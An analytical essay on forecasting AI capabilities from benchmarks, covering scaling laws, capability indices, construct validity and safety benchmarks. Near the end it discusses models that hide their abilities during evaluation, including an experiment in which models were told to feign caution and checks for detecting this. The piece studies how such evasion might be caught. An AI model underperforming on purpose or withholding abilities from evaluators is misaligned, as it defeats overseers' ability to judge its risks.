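The three capabilities are the first three principal components of eight benchmark scores for 77 base models from 21 families. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the three together for about 97%. But Ruan and colleagues did not rescale the benchmarks to equal variance, so those with widely spread scores influence the components most. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, ranged from 27% to 89%, while scores on TruthfulQA ranged only from 32% to 60%. The components could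 miss much of the variation in TruthfulQA scores and still account for that much of the total variance.

Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9). Most families have only a few models, which makes such a close fit easier to get.

To test the second equation, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of the 30 larger ones. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, on which small models do little better than chance and larger ones seem to improve suddenly. Predictions from the capabilities were much more accurate than those from training compute or model size. The same method predicted GPT-4's results on two suites of agentic tasks from those of weaker models, but the test held out only the top 10% of models,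 which can't have been more than about three on either suite.

They also published their fitted equations in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The equations again predicted performance better than compute did, though they were somewhat off for school mathematics problems answered without step-by-step reasoning.

These are good tests of the second equation, but not of a complete forecast. The researchers estimated each newer model's capabilities from its own benchmark scores, so they were predicting one test result from others available at the same time. They also predicted only test results, so it remains open whether the intercepts and loadings would be the same in deployment.

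#### A loading that changed with the prompt

The fitted equations contain a real example of what a change of conditions can do. The researchers gave models the same school mathematics problems in two ways, asking for the answer directly or asking for step-by-step reasoning first. With C as training compute in units of 10²¹ operations, on a scale based on the Llama 2 family, the equations are

**direct answer: log-odds = 1.09 × log₁₀C − 4.77**

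**step-by-step reasoning: log-odds = 2.04 × log₁₀C − 5.53**

These give success rates of 6% and 17% at the compute of Llama 2 7B, and 17% and 61% at the compute of Llama 2 70B, which is ten times as much. A forecaster who had tested only direct answers would have underestimated the success rate for users who asked for reasoning by about 10 points on the small model and about 44 points on the large one. The error grew as the models improved because the loading had nearly doubled.

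The two agentic suites also draw on different abilities. On AgentBench, a ten-point gain in general knowledge raises the predicted log-odds by 0.23, and the same gain in school mathematics lowers them by 0.04. On AgentBoard, the figures are −0.01 for knowledge and +0.23 for mathematics. Programming has a large weight on both. The weights are rough because they come from fewer than thirty models, but the differences should make a forecaster hesitate to apply one suite's weights to the other, let alone to a workplace.

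### What later work has corrected

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews evidence that predicting task performance is much noisier than predicting training loss, a model's error in predicting text. Training on test tasks can also make performance look more predictable and distort comparisons over time, because newer models have often had more of this training. A forecaster could mistake its effects for general ability and expect gains in use that never come. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* warns about shared test formats, which could cause a similar mistake because anything that raises several benchmark scores at once affects the components derived from them.

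Missing scores are a practical problem because the method needs a nearly complete block of benchmark results. The original data was missing fewer than 5% of its scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* applied the method to a score matrix with 76.7% of the cells empty, either by keeping only the eight best-covered benchmarks or by filling in the whole table first. The paper's own method, BenchPress, did better, possibly because it uses every score a model has instead of a fixed set.

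*Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) extends the approach to tasks that systems work on for a long time. It uses capability scores to predict how well a model performs at first and how much it improves with more computation, and it fits a separate relationship for each category of task. This is a sensible precaution because it lets the loadings differ between categories, but each category then needs enough data of its own.

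### How the errors grow

Suppose that performance is measured in log-odds, that the factor grows by one unit a year, and that the loading in tests is 0.8. If performance in use is lower than in tests by a fixed amount d, the factor has to rise further before performance reaches the predicted level. The forecast is late by

**delay = d / (loading × growth per year)**

A deficit of 0.8 therefore means a delay of 0.8 / (0.8 × 1), or one year. The delay is the same at every level of performance, so a forecaster who measures the deficit once can correct all later forecasts.

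A lower loading is harder to correct. In the earlier example of four loadings, one task's loading fell from 0.80 in the test to 0.20 in use. For a two-unit gain in the factor, the test loading implies an improvement of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, but users get only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. A success rate that starts at 50% would therefore rise to 60% instead of 83%, and reaching 83% would take eight years instead of two.

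| Years from now | Forecast from tests | Intercept lower by 0.8 | Loading of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

After one year, the lower intercept causes the larger shortfall, 0.8 compared with 0.6 for the lower loading. After four years, the shortfall from the lower loading is three times as large as the one from the lower intercept. A forecaster can't distinguish the two from a single comparison between tests and use, and so needs results from at least two levels of the factor. A weaker correlation would not be enough evidence of a lower loading, since noise or a narrow range of models can also weaken a correlation.

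#### When a second factor begins to matter

A forecast can also fail even if every loading stays the same. Suppose success in use has a loading of 0.8 on general ability and 0.5 on a second ability, such as coping with unclear instructions. In the past, developers raised the second ability by 0.6 units for each unit of general ability. A forecaster who fits a single factor to past results in use will find a loading of 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.1 and predict an improvement of 2.2 from a two-unit gain in general ability. If the second ability then stops improving, the actual improvement will be 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

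Adding up abilities in this way also assumes that strength in one can make up for weakness in another, which is often untrue at work. If a job has two independent steps and a system succeeds at each 60% of the time, it finishes 36% of jobs. Raising the success rate on the first step to 99% brings this to 59%, and even a perfect first step would bring it only to 60%.

Ruan and colleagues may have found such a case. Results on one transliteration task did not follow the predicted curve, and they suggest that their benchmarks may not have covered the necessary skills. Adding more factors only partly solves the problem, because some factors are hard to measure. Four of the six benchmark factors in *AI Cartography* had reliabilities below 0.3, and a forecaster can hardly project the growth of something measured so poorly.

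### The Epoch index and METR's time horizons

Many current forecasts use the Epoch Capabilities Index as the factor. The index combines dozens of benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the models that had the highest index value at their release. In data from 1 September 2026, the highest value has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier, non-reasoning models. The newer line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176.

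The interval covers uncertainty in the index values and scatter around the line, but not another change of pace. Extending the older line to June 2026 gives about 144, whereas Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. The date of the change is also uncertain. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that growth accelerated in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, and warned that values from before 2023 are very uncertain.

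METR's time horizon is the length of task a model completes at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate and three or four hours at 80%. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Forecasters often use the rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five index points. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles 2.8 times a year, or about every four months. The prediction interval for January 2027 is ten points wide, so even if the rule is exact, the upper end of the implied horizon range is four times the lower end. The rule is a loading that forecasters estimated from earlier models on METR's tasks, and it may not hold for newer models or other work.

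These inputs strongly affect published forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, adopted METR's revised horizons and data from new models in early 2026. One of its forecasters then moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work.

The blogger Zvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people reconsidered their forecasts again after METR reported on the pace of progress at Anthropic. He cautions that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can move the predicted dates a lot. Noahpinion points out in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that the METR report used Anthropic's own capability index and unpublished data. Outsiders therefore can't check how closely that index matches results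 in deployment.

### OpenAI's research tasks

A few AI companies have begun to publish how long a task their systems can handle in their own work. In September 2026, OpenAI reported how often its models completed internal research tasks, grouped by how long each task would take a person. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam notes that the models succeeded without human help on only 86% of tasks shorter than 15 minutes. He puts their 80% horizon at roughly 15 minutes between January and July. The index and the rule of thumb imply a horizon 16 times as long, about four hours, for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July.

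In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI updated in November, and similar ones published by Google, to derive 80% horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. Estimates from the index are 33 and 41 times as long, and he concludes that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work.

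Suppose first that the whole gap is a lower intercept. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, or 20 index points, which is about 17 months of progress at 14 points a year. A ratio of 33 is about five doublings, or 22 months, so even a gap that large would delay a forecast by less than two years. Naam recognises that exponential growth quickly closes such gaps, so his argument depends on horizons in use also growing more slowly.

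There is some evidence of a lower loading. Between January and July 2026, Epoch's trend line rose by about seven points, which by the rule of thumb should have made the 80% horizon about 2.6 times as long. Yet Naam reports that OpenAI's results for July were similar to the average for the whole period. He also finds that the horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

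If the slower growth continued, the forecasts would soon be far off. Suppose horizons in use double with every 15 index points instead of every five. Over two years at 14 points a year, the predicted horizon would become 49 times as long and the actual one less than four times as long. The existing gap would widen by a factor of 13.

There are several reasons not to read this slope off OpenAI's data yet:

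- The tasks differ. METR times people who are generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. Applying that factor in full would reduce the ratio of 33 to about 3.
- The mix of tasks can change. Researchers who trust a better model will probably give it harder work, which would hold down the measured horizon even if the model improved.
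- The models differ. The estimates from the index are for particular released models, while a company's records cover whatever its staff were using.
- People at OpenAI can step in. A researcher who corrects a model after five minutes prevents an unaided success that might have come later, whereas a benchmark normally lets the model finish.

Naam says the comparison isn't like for like. The long horizons on one side are also extrapolations from the index, not measurements. The data are good evidence that a four-hour benchmark horizon does not mean four hours of reliable, unaided research, but much weaker evidence about how fast the gap is growing.

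### Whether an index can still predict direction and order

Forecasters can accept all of this and still defend a broad index. As long as performance in use loads positively on the index, a rise in the index should bring some improvement, and a model with a higher value should usually do better. A forecaster who knows that the levels will be wrong can measure the gap and adjust. Naam acknowledges that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, predicts that benchmark horizons will differ from real ones.

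Some evidence supports the claim about order. *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026), a study of how AI systems improve at physical tasks, compared six systems over repeated rounds of attempts. Their ranking by the average of four public capability scores exactly matched their ranking by best result up to round 17. A perfect match would happen by chance once in 720 times, provided that the researchers chose the average before they saw the results. A second prediction, about which system in each pair would reach a set level of performance first, was also right for every pair. But six systems is a very small sample, and the tasks were again part of a test. Ndzomga's agent benchmarks gave a similar result on a larger scale, with rankings that stayed predictable when the scores did not.

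A lower loading also makes it harder to predict which of two models will do better. Suppose two models differ by one unit on the factor, and each model's performance also has its own random deviation with a standard deviation of 0.5. With a loading of 0.8, the model with the higher factor value does better 87% of the time. With a loading of 0.2, it does better only 61% of the time. The index would still be right more often than not, but it would be a poor basis for choosing between the two models.

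#### A backtest on results in use

A backtest could show how much of this defence holds. Forecasters would take an outcome that a company has recorded in the same way for at least two years, such as the share of hour-long programming tasks that models finish without help. They would fit the relationship between that outcome and the index using only models released before a cut-off date, then predict the results of later models. They would also have to use the index values available at the cut-off, because Epoch re-estimates the whole scale as new scores arrive.

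To test the complete chain, forecasters would also need to predict the later index values from the date alone. Otherwise, their forecasts would rely partly on the later models' own benchmark scores, as in the tests by Ruan and colleagues. They should publish their equations in advance, as Ruan and colleagues did.

To show that it adds something to a forecast, the index should have to predict better than two simple alternatives, one that assumes nothing changes and one that extends the past trend in the outcome itself. Almost any rising index will predict the direction correctly while models are improving, so getting the direction right would be weak support. Better support would be correct predictions of which of two models released at about the same time does better, and 90% intervals that contain about 90% of the later results.

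The company should also keep a fixed sample of old tasks and run every new model on it. If models improve on the old tasks while the recorded horizon stays flat, researchers are probably giving them harder work. If results on the old tasks also stay flat, the loading in use really is lower than the tests suggest. This need not be expensive, because 12 carefully chosen models gave nearly the same predictions as all 47 in the study by Ruan and colleagues, though a company's tasks might require more models because their outcomes are noisier.

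## What a changed structure means for claims based on evaluations

Someone who approves a model because of a test score may never learn that they relied on the wrong loading, because few people go back and compare the score with what happened, whereas a forecaster who makes the same mistake finds out when the predicted date passes. Judgements based on test scores can also have legal consequences. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* points out that the EU's AI Act allows benchmarks to be used as evidence that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk.

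*Construct validity* is the evidence that a score measures the ability it is said to measure. That ability, such as reasoning or honesty, is called the *construct*, and nobody can observe it directly. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. Anyone who concludes that the model reasons well assumes that it would also do well on differently worded questions, in other formats and in deployment.

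Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, lists three kinds of evidence:

- The test covers the whole ability, including the parts that are hard to score (content validity).
- The score agrees with an outside measure, such as results in deployment (criterion validity, which includes predictive validity).
- The score correlates strongly with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and less strongly with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity).

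### Why a strong factor is not enough

A strong general factor is evidence only of convergence. If a mathematics benchmark correlates as closely with a history trivia benchmark as with other mathematics benchmarks, the correlations support a claim about general ability to do well on benchmarks, not specifically mathematical ability.

Benchmarks can also agree because they share a flaw. Caban cites an experiment in which the success rates of customer-service agents varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Two benchmarks that use the same model as the customer could agree closely and both be poor at predicting how well agents serve real people.

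Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for both kinds of correlational evidence. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight that were saturated or had formatting problems, and sorted the rest by the concept each is meant to measure. Capability benchmarks for different concepts, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlated as strongly as benchmarks for the same concept. By contrast, safety benchmarks for refusal or bias often had correlations near or below zero with other benchmarks for the same concept, although this may only mean that "bias" covers several different things.

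A shared format sometimes added more to the correlation between two benchmarks than a shared concept did. Desai and colleagues estimated both effects among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found a coefficient of 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they reduced format to two categories, tests graded by a language model and all others, the effect of a shared concept disappeared. Format and concept probably overlap in this sample, which makes their effects hard to separate. Even so, anyone who attributes a correlation to a shared ability should first check whether the tests share a grader.

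These patterns held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. This suggests that they are stable over time, but it doesn't show whether they hold in deployment, because every score came from single questions graded automatically.

### The structured capabilities model

Some researchers try to make the factors themselves more valid. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Ryan Kearns argues that existing methods confuse a model's abilities with its size. Factor analysis ignores size, so the largest factor may end up standing for it. Observational scaling laws use principal components, which also absorb the quirks of each benchmark. The *structured capabilities model* combines the two approaches in four steps:

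1. Correct each score for guessing and stretch the scale near 100%. If c is the score from pure guessing, the new score is log((score − c) / (1 − score)), apart from a constant and a multiplier. On a task with five options, c is 0.2, so a score of 60% becomes 0 and a score of 90% becomes 1.95.
2. Fit the usual factor equation to the new scores, with five factors.
3. Explain each factor by the model's size, as **factor = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder**.
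4. Estimate the loadings, weights and errors together.

The remainder in the third step is essential, although the thesis leaves it out of its main equation. Without it, all five factors would be multiples of the same number, and two models of equal size would have the same abilities.

Kearns fitted this to the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning puzzles. Scores on the tasks correlated at 0.64 on average, or 0.48 after controlling for model size.

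#### Comparison with factor analysis

The comparison with ordinary factor analysis covered only how well each version fitted the data. With the stretched scores, the version without model size had a slightly better absolute fit, with an RMSEA of 0.062 against 0.068. The version with size did better on the AIC and BIC, which penalise complexity. But that version is also given each model's size, so part of its advantage only confirms that size helps to predict scores.

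In ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. In the structured model, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion created by size, but the thesis's factor analysis of the stretched scores gave almost the same split, 41% and 37%, with no information about size. The change of scale therefore broke up the dominant factor. The average correlation of 0.48 after controlling for size is also high enough to be consistent with a general ability.

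#### Comparison on held-out tasks

To test prediction, Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. He then fitted weights on the 80% of models that scored lowest on the missing task and used them to predict the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error, on the stretched scale, was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for principal components and 3.561 for size alone.

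The structured model predicted 12 of the 19 tasks better than principal components did, but its overall lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). A task-by-task comparison, which is more sensitive, still gives a p-value of about 0.18. One task, about the order of events, accounts for 70% of the gap. The principal components were also computed from raw scores, so the stretched scale may explain part of the lead. Ordinary factor analysis was not included in this test, so it remains unknown whether adding size improves predictions. The missing task was always another multiple-choice puzzle from the same collection, so even a clear lead would have been weak evidence about work outside the test.

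### How safety scores came to track capability

Construct validity matters especially for safety benchmarks, because a developer can present a higher score as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how much of that progress was just greater capability. They used the first principal component of twelve capability benchmarks to give each model a capability score, then correlated these scores with the models' scores on dozens of safety tests.

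Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.82 for a test of ethical knowledge and 0.89 for a reading test that researchers used to study the supervision of very capable AI. It was low or negative for most tests of bias and for tests of whether models can be tricked into giving harmful answers. More capable models were also more sycophantic, meaning they were more likely to repeat the user's opinion.

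Ren and colleagues ran separate analyses for base models, which only predict text, and for chat models.

| | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 27 | 26 |
| Variance in capability scores explained by the first component | 78.3% | 70.8% |
| Correlation of capability with MT-Bench (quality of conversation) | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Correlation with TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 0.70 | 0.81 |
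| Correlation with resistance to sycophancy | −0.66 | −0.67 |

Chat training seems to have tied two of the safety tests more closely to capability while slightly weakening the general factor. But with so few models, the differences for MT-Bench and TruthfulQA are each only about one standard error. The models are also at least two generations out of date, so the figures describe 2024 rather than current systems.

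When a safety benchmark correlates highly with capability, a higher score is no evidence of safety gains beyond those a larger model would have brought anyway. The benchmark can still be useful, because more capable models may really be more truthful.

### Separating safety from reasoning

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has since separated the two at the level of single questions. It applies item response theory with several abilities to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, answered by 100 open-weight models. Using no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure, the method found two main dimensions, which Ai2 calls general reasoning and safety. Here are some of the benchmarks' correlations with them. The signs of Ai2's safety values are reversed here so that higher means safer, since a factor's direction is arbitrary.

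| Benchmark | What it tests | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.89 | −0.21 |

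The result for BBQ matters because BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report for a new commercial model, according to Desai and colleagues. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

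BenchMIRT's single safety dimension depends on the choice of benchmarks, as Ai2 acknowledges. Most of BenchMIRT's safety tests measure whether models refuse harmful requests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* used a different set of eight safety benchmarks and found three factors among 134 models: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of requests whose harm depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01). A developer who reports a high "safety" score from refusal tests has therefore shown little about whether the model tells the truth.

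The models in BenchMIRT date from March 2025 or earlier. A hundred models is also a small panel for this kind of analysis, given the estimation problems Jiang and colleagues found in their simulations.

### Four decisions and what each one needs

How much a changed structure matters depends on how the score is used. Some decisions are still sound after large changes between testing and deployment, while others become unsound after a small one.

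| Decision | What has to carry over | What can change without harm |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model for a job | The order of the candidates on that job | Average scores |
| Replacing a costly test with a cheap one | The equation that links the two tests | Correlations with other tests |
| Dropping a benchmark as redundant | A very high correlation, in future models too | Average scores |
| Ruling out a dangerous ability | Loading, intercept and small errors, for the model in question | Almost nothing |

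#### Choosing a model for a job

A company choosing a customer service model needs to know which candidate will serve its customers best. A uniform fall in scores matters only if the company is also deciding whether any candidate is good enough. The simplest way to compare the candidates is to test them on a sample of the company's own requests.

When only public scores are available, a lead on a relevant benchmark is useful only if it is wide. An average over many benchmarks can be misleading. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones, so the two kinds of score were negatively correlated (−0.67 to −0.77). A very strict model will get the best average on a suite with several tests of refusing harmful requests and one test of unnecessary refusals, even though customers with ordinary questions might find that model the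 most annoying.

#### Replacing a costly test with a cheap one

The safest replacement is a shorter version of the same test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested a method that chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers. On three benchmarks, about ten questions ranked new models almost as the full test did, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, at 1% to 3% of the cost. The advantage over random questions faded as the test grew longer, and by 50 questions, a random selection estimated scores at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

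A different test is a riskier substitute, even when the correlation ρ is high. Someone who predicts the costly score from the cheap one will have a typical error of

**spread of the costly scores × √(1 − ρ²)**

If scores on a costly test have a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.9 with the scores used to predict them, the typical prediction error is still 8.7 points. A developer who has to be 95% sure that a model scores at least 70% on the costly test therefore needs a predicted score of about 84%. A margin calculated from test data doesn't account for a loading or intercept that changes in deployment.

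When an easier test stands in for an ability that is hard to measure, its scores must also keep tracking that ability once people rely on them. A developer can train for the test without improving the ability. Ai2 warns of a related abuse, in which someone uses question-level estimates to remove the most informative safety questions, leaving a test that an unsafe model could pass.

#### Dropping a benchmark as redundant

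HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both test whether models refuse harmful requests, and their scores correlate at 0.89 in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. An evaluator short of money could reasonably drop one of them. Dropping the test of unnecessary refusals would be a mistake, even though its fairly strong negative correlation with both makes its scores partly predictable. That correlation exists because current models tend to become less helpful as they become more cautious. A developer who taught a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones would break that pattern, and evaluators would miss the improvement without the test.

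Whether a score is redundant also depends on what the evaluator is comparing. The Brier score measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from what turns out to be true, so it reflects both errors in the model's confidence and the model's accuracy. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.955 between Brier scores and accuracy across different chat models, so the Brier score adds little information beyond accuracy when ranking them. But when an evaluator compares two ways of adjusting one model's confidence, accuracy stays about the same, and the evaluator can use the Brier score to tell which adjustment is better.

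*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues against validating one safety benchmark against another, because they target different kinds of harm. A low correlation with other benchmarks is therefore no reason to distrust a test of a rare harm. Even if the correlation is high, that is only a weak reason to drop the test.

#### Ruling out a dangerous ability

Suppose a developer claims in a safety report that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon because it did badly on a written biology test. That conclusion requires much more than a good correlation between test scores and the dangerous ability across past models. If the correlation is 0.9, scores follow a bell curve, and the model is one standard deviation below average on the test, it has a 2% chance of being above average in the dangerous ability. If the correlation under conditions of real misuse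 is only 0.5, the chance is 28%.

A low score can also have causes other than inability. WMDP tests for knowledge that could help someone misuse a biological agent or break into a computer, and it scores a refusal as a wrong answer. Someone who gets past a model's refusals will have access to whatever it knows. WMDP scores usually track general reasoning scores closely, so a low WMDP score needs explaining when the model reasons well. The developer may have successfully removed the knowledge, or the model may be withholding it.

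Evaluators have some ways to detect models that hide their normal behavior. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes an experiment in which models were instructed to be extremely cautious during a test of harmful requests. A check for improbable patterns, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones, caught 90% of cases where the caution applied to only one kind of harm, but just 35% of cases where it applied to every question. Adding a comparison with the model's earlier results raised detection to at least 94% for both. However, these models were following a simple instruction, and a model trained to avoid detection might well evade both checks. The experiment also tested refusals rather than hidden knowledge.

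Some dangerous abilities have no public test. Caban cites an analysis of almost 195,000 benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Anyone who infers from public benchmarks that a model lacks these abilities is relying on correlations between benchmark scores and the abilities that nobody has measured.

### When a correlated test is good enough

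Direct measurement is sometimes too dangerous. For example, testing directly whether a model can help people make a weapon would mean letting them try. In other cases, it is too expensive. Even the short automated tests run by Desai and colleagues took about 1,050 hours on powerful processors, and a trial with doctors or engineers would cost far more. In such cases, refusing to use indirect evidence would mean deciding with no evidence.

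A correlated test is easiest to defend when a high score leads to closer study. A false alarm then wastes some time and money, and the correlation only has to be strong enough to catch most of the models that need attention. Using a low score to skip further study is harder to defend, because an error can harm other people.

A low score is better evidence that a model can't do a dangerous task when the test measures a skill the task requires. A model that fails to find simple faults in a program, even with good tools and many attempts, is unlikely to break into a well-defended network by itself. This argument is based on what the task requires, so it could hold even if the correlations change. It also depends on the testers having got the model's best performance and on no human expert supplying the missing skill.

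If the argument does rest on a correlation, that correlation should have been measured on recent models with similar training and tools. At least two tests with different formats should support the same conclusion, and the developer should not have trained for either of them. A few direct measurements are also necessary, and they should be repeated as new models appear. The best models to measure are those that don't fit the usual pattern. For example, a strong reasoner with an unusually low score for dangerous knowledge should be measured before a weak model with an expected low score.
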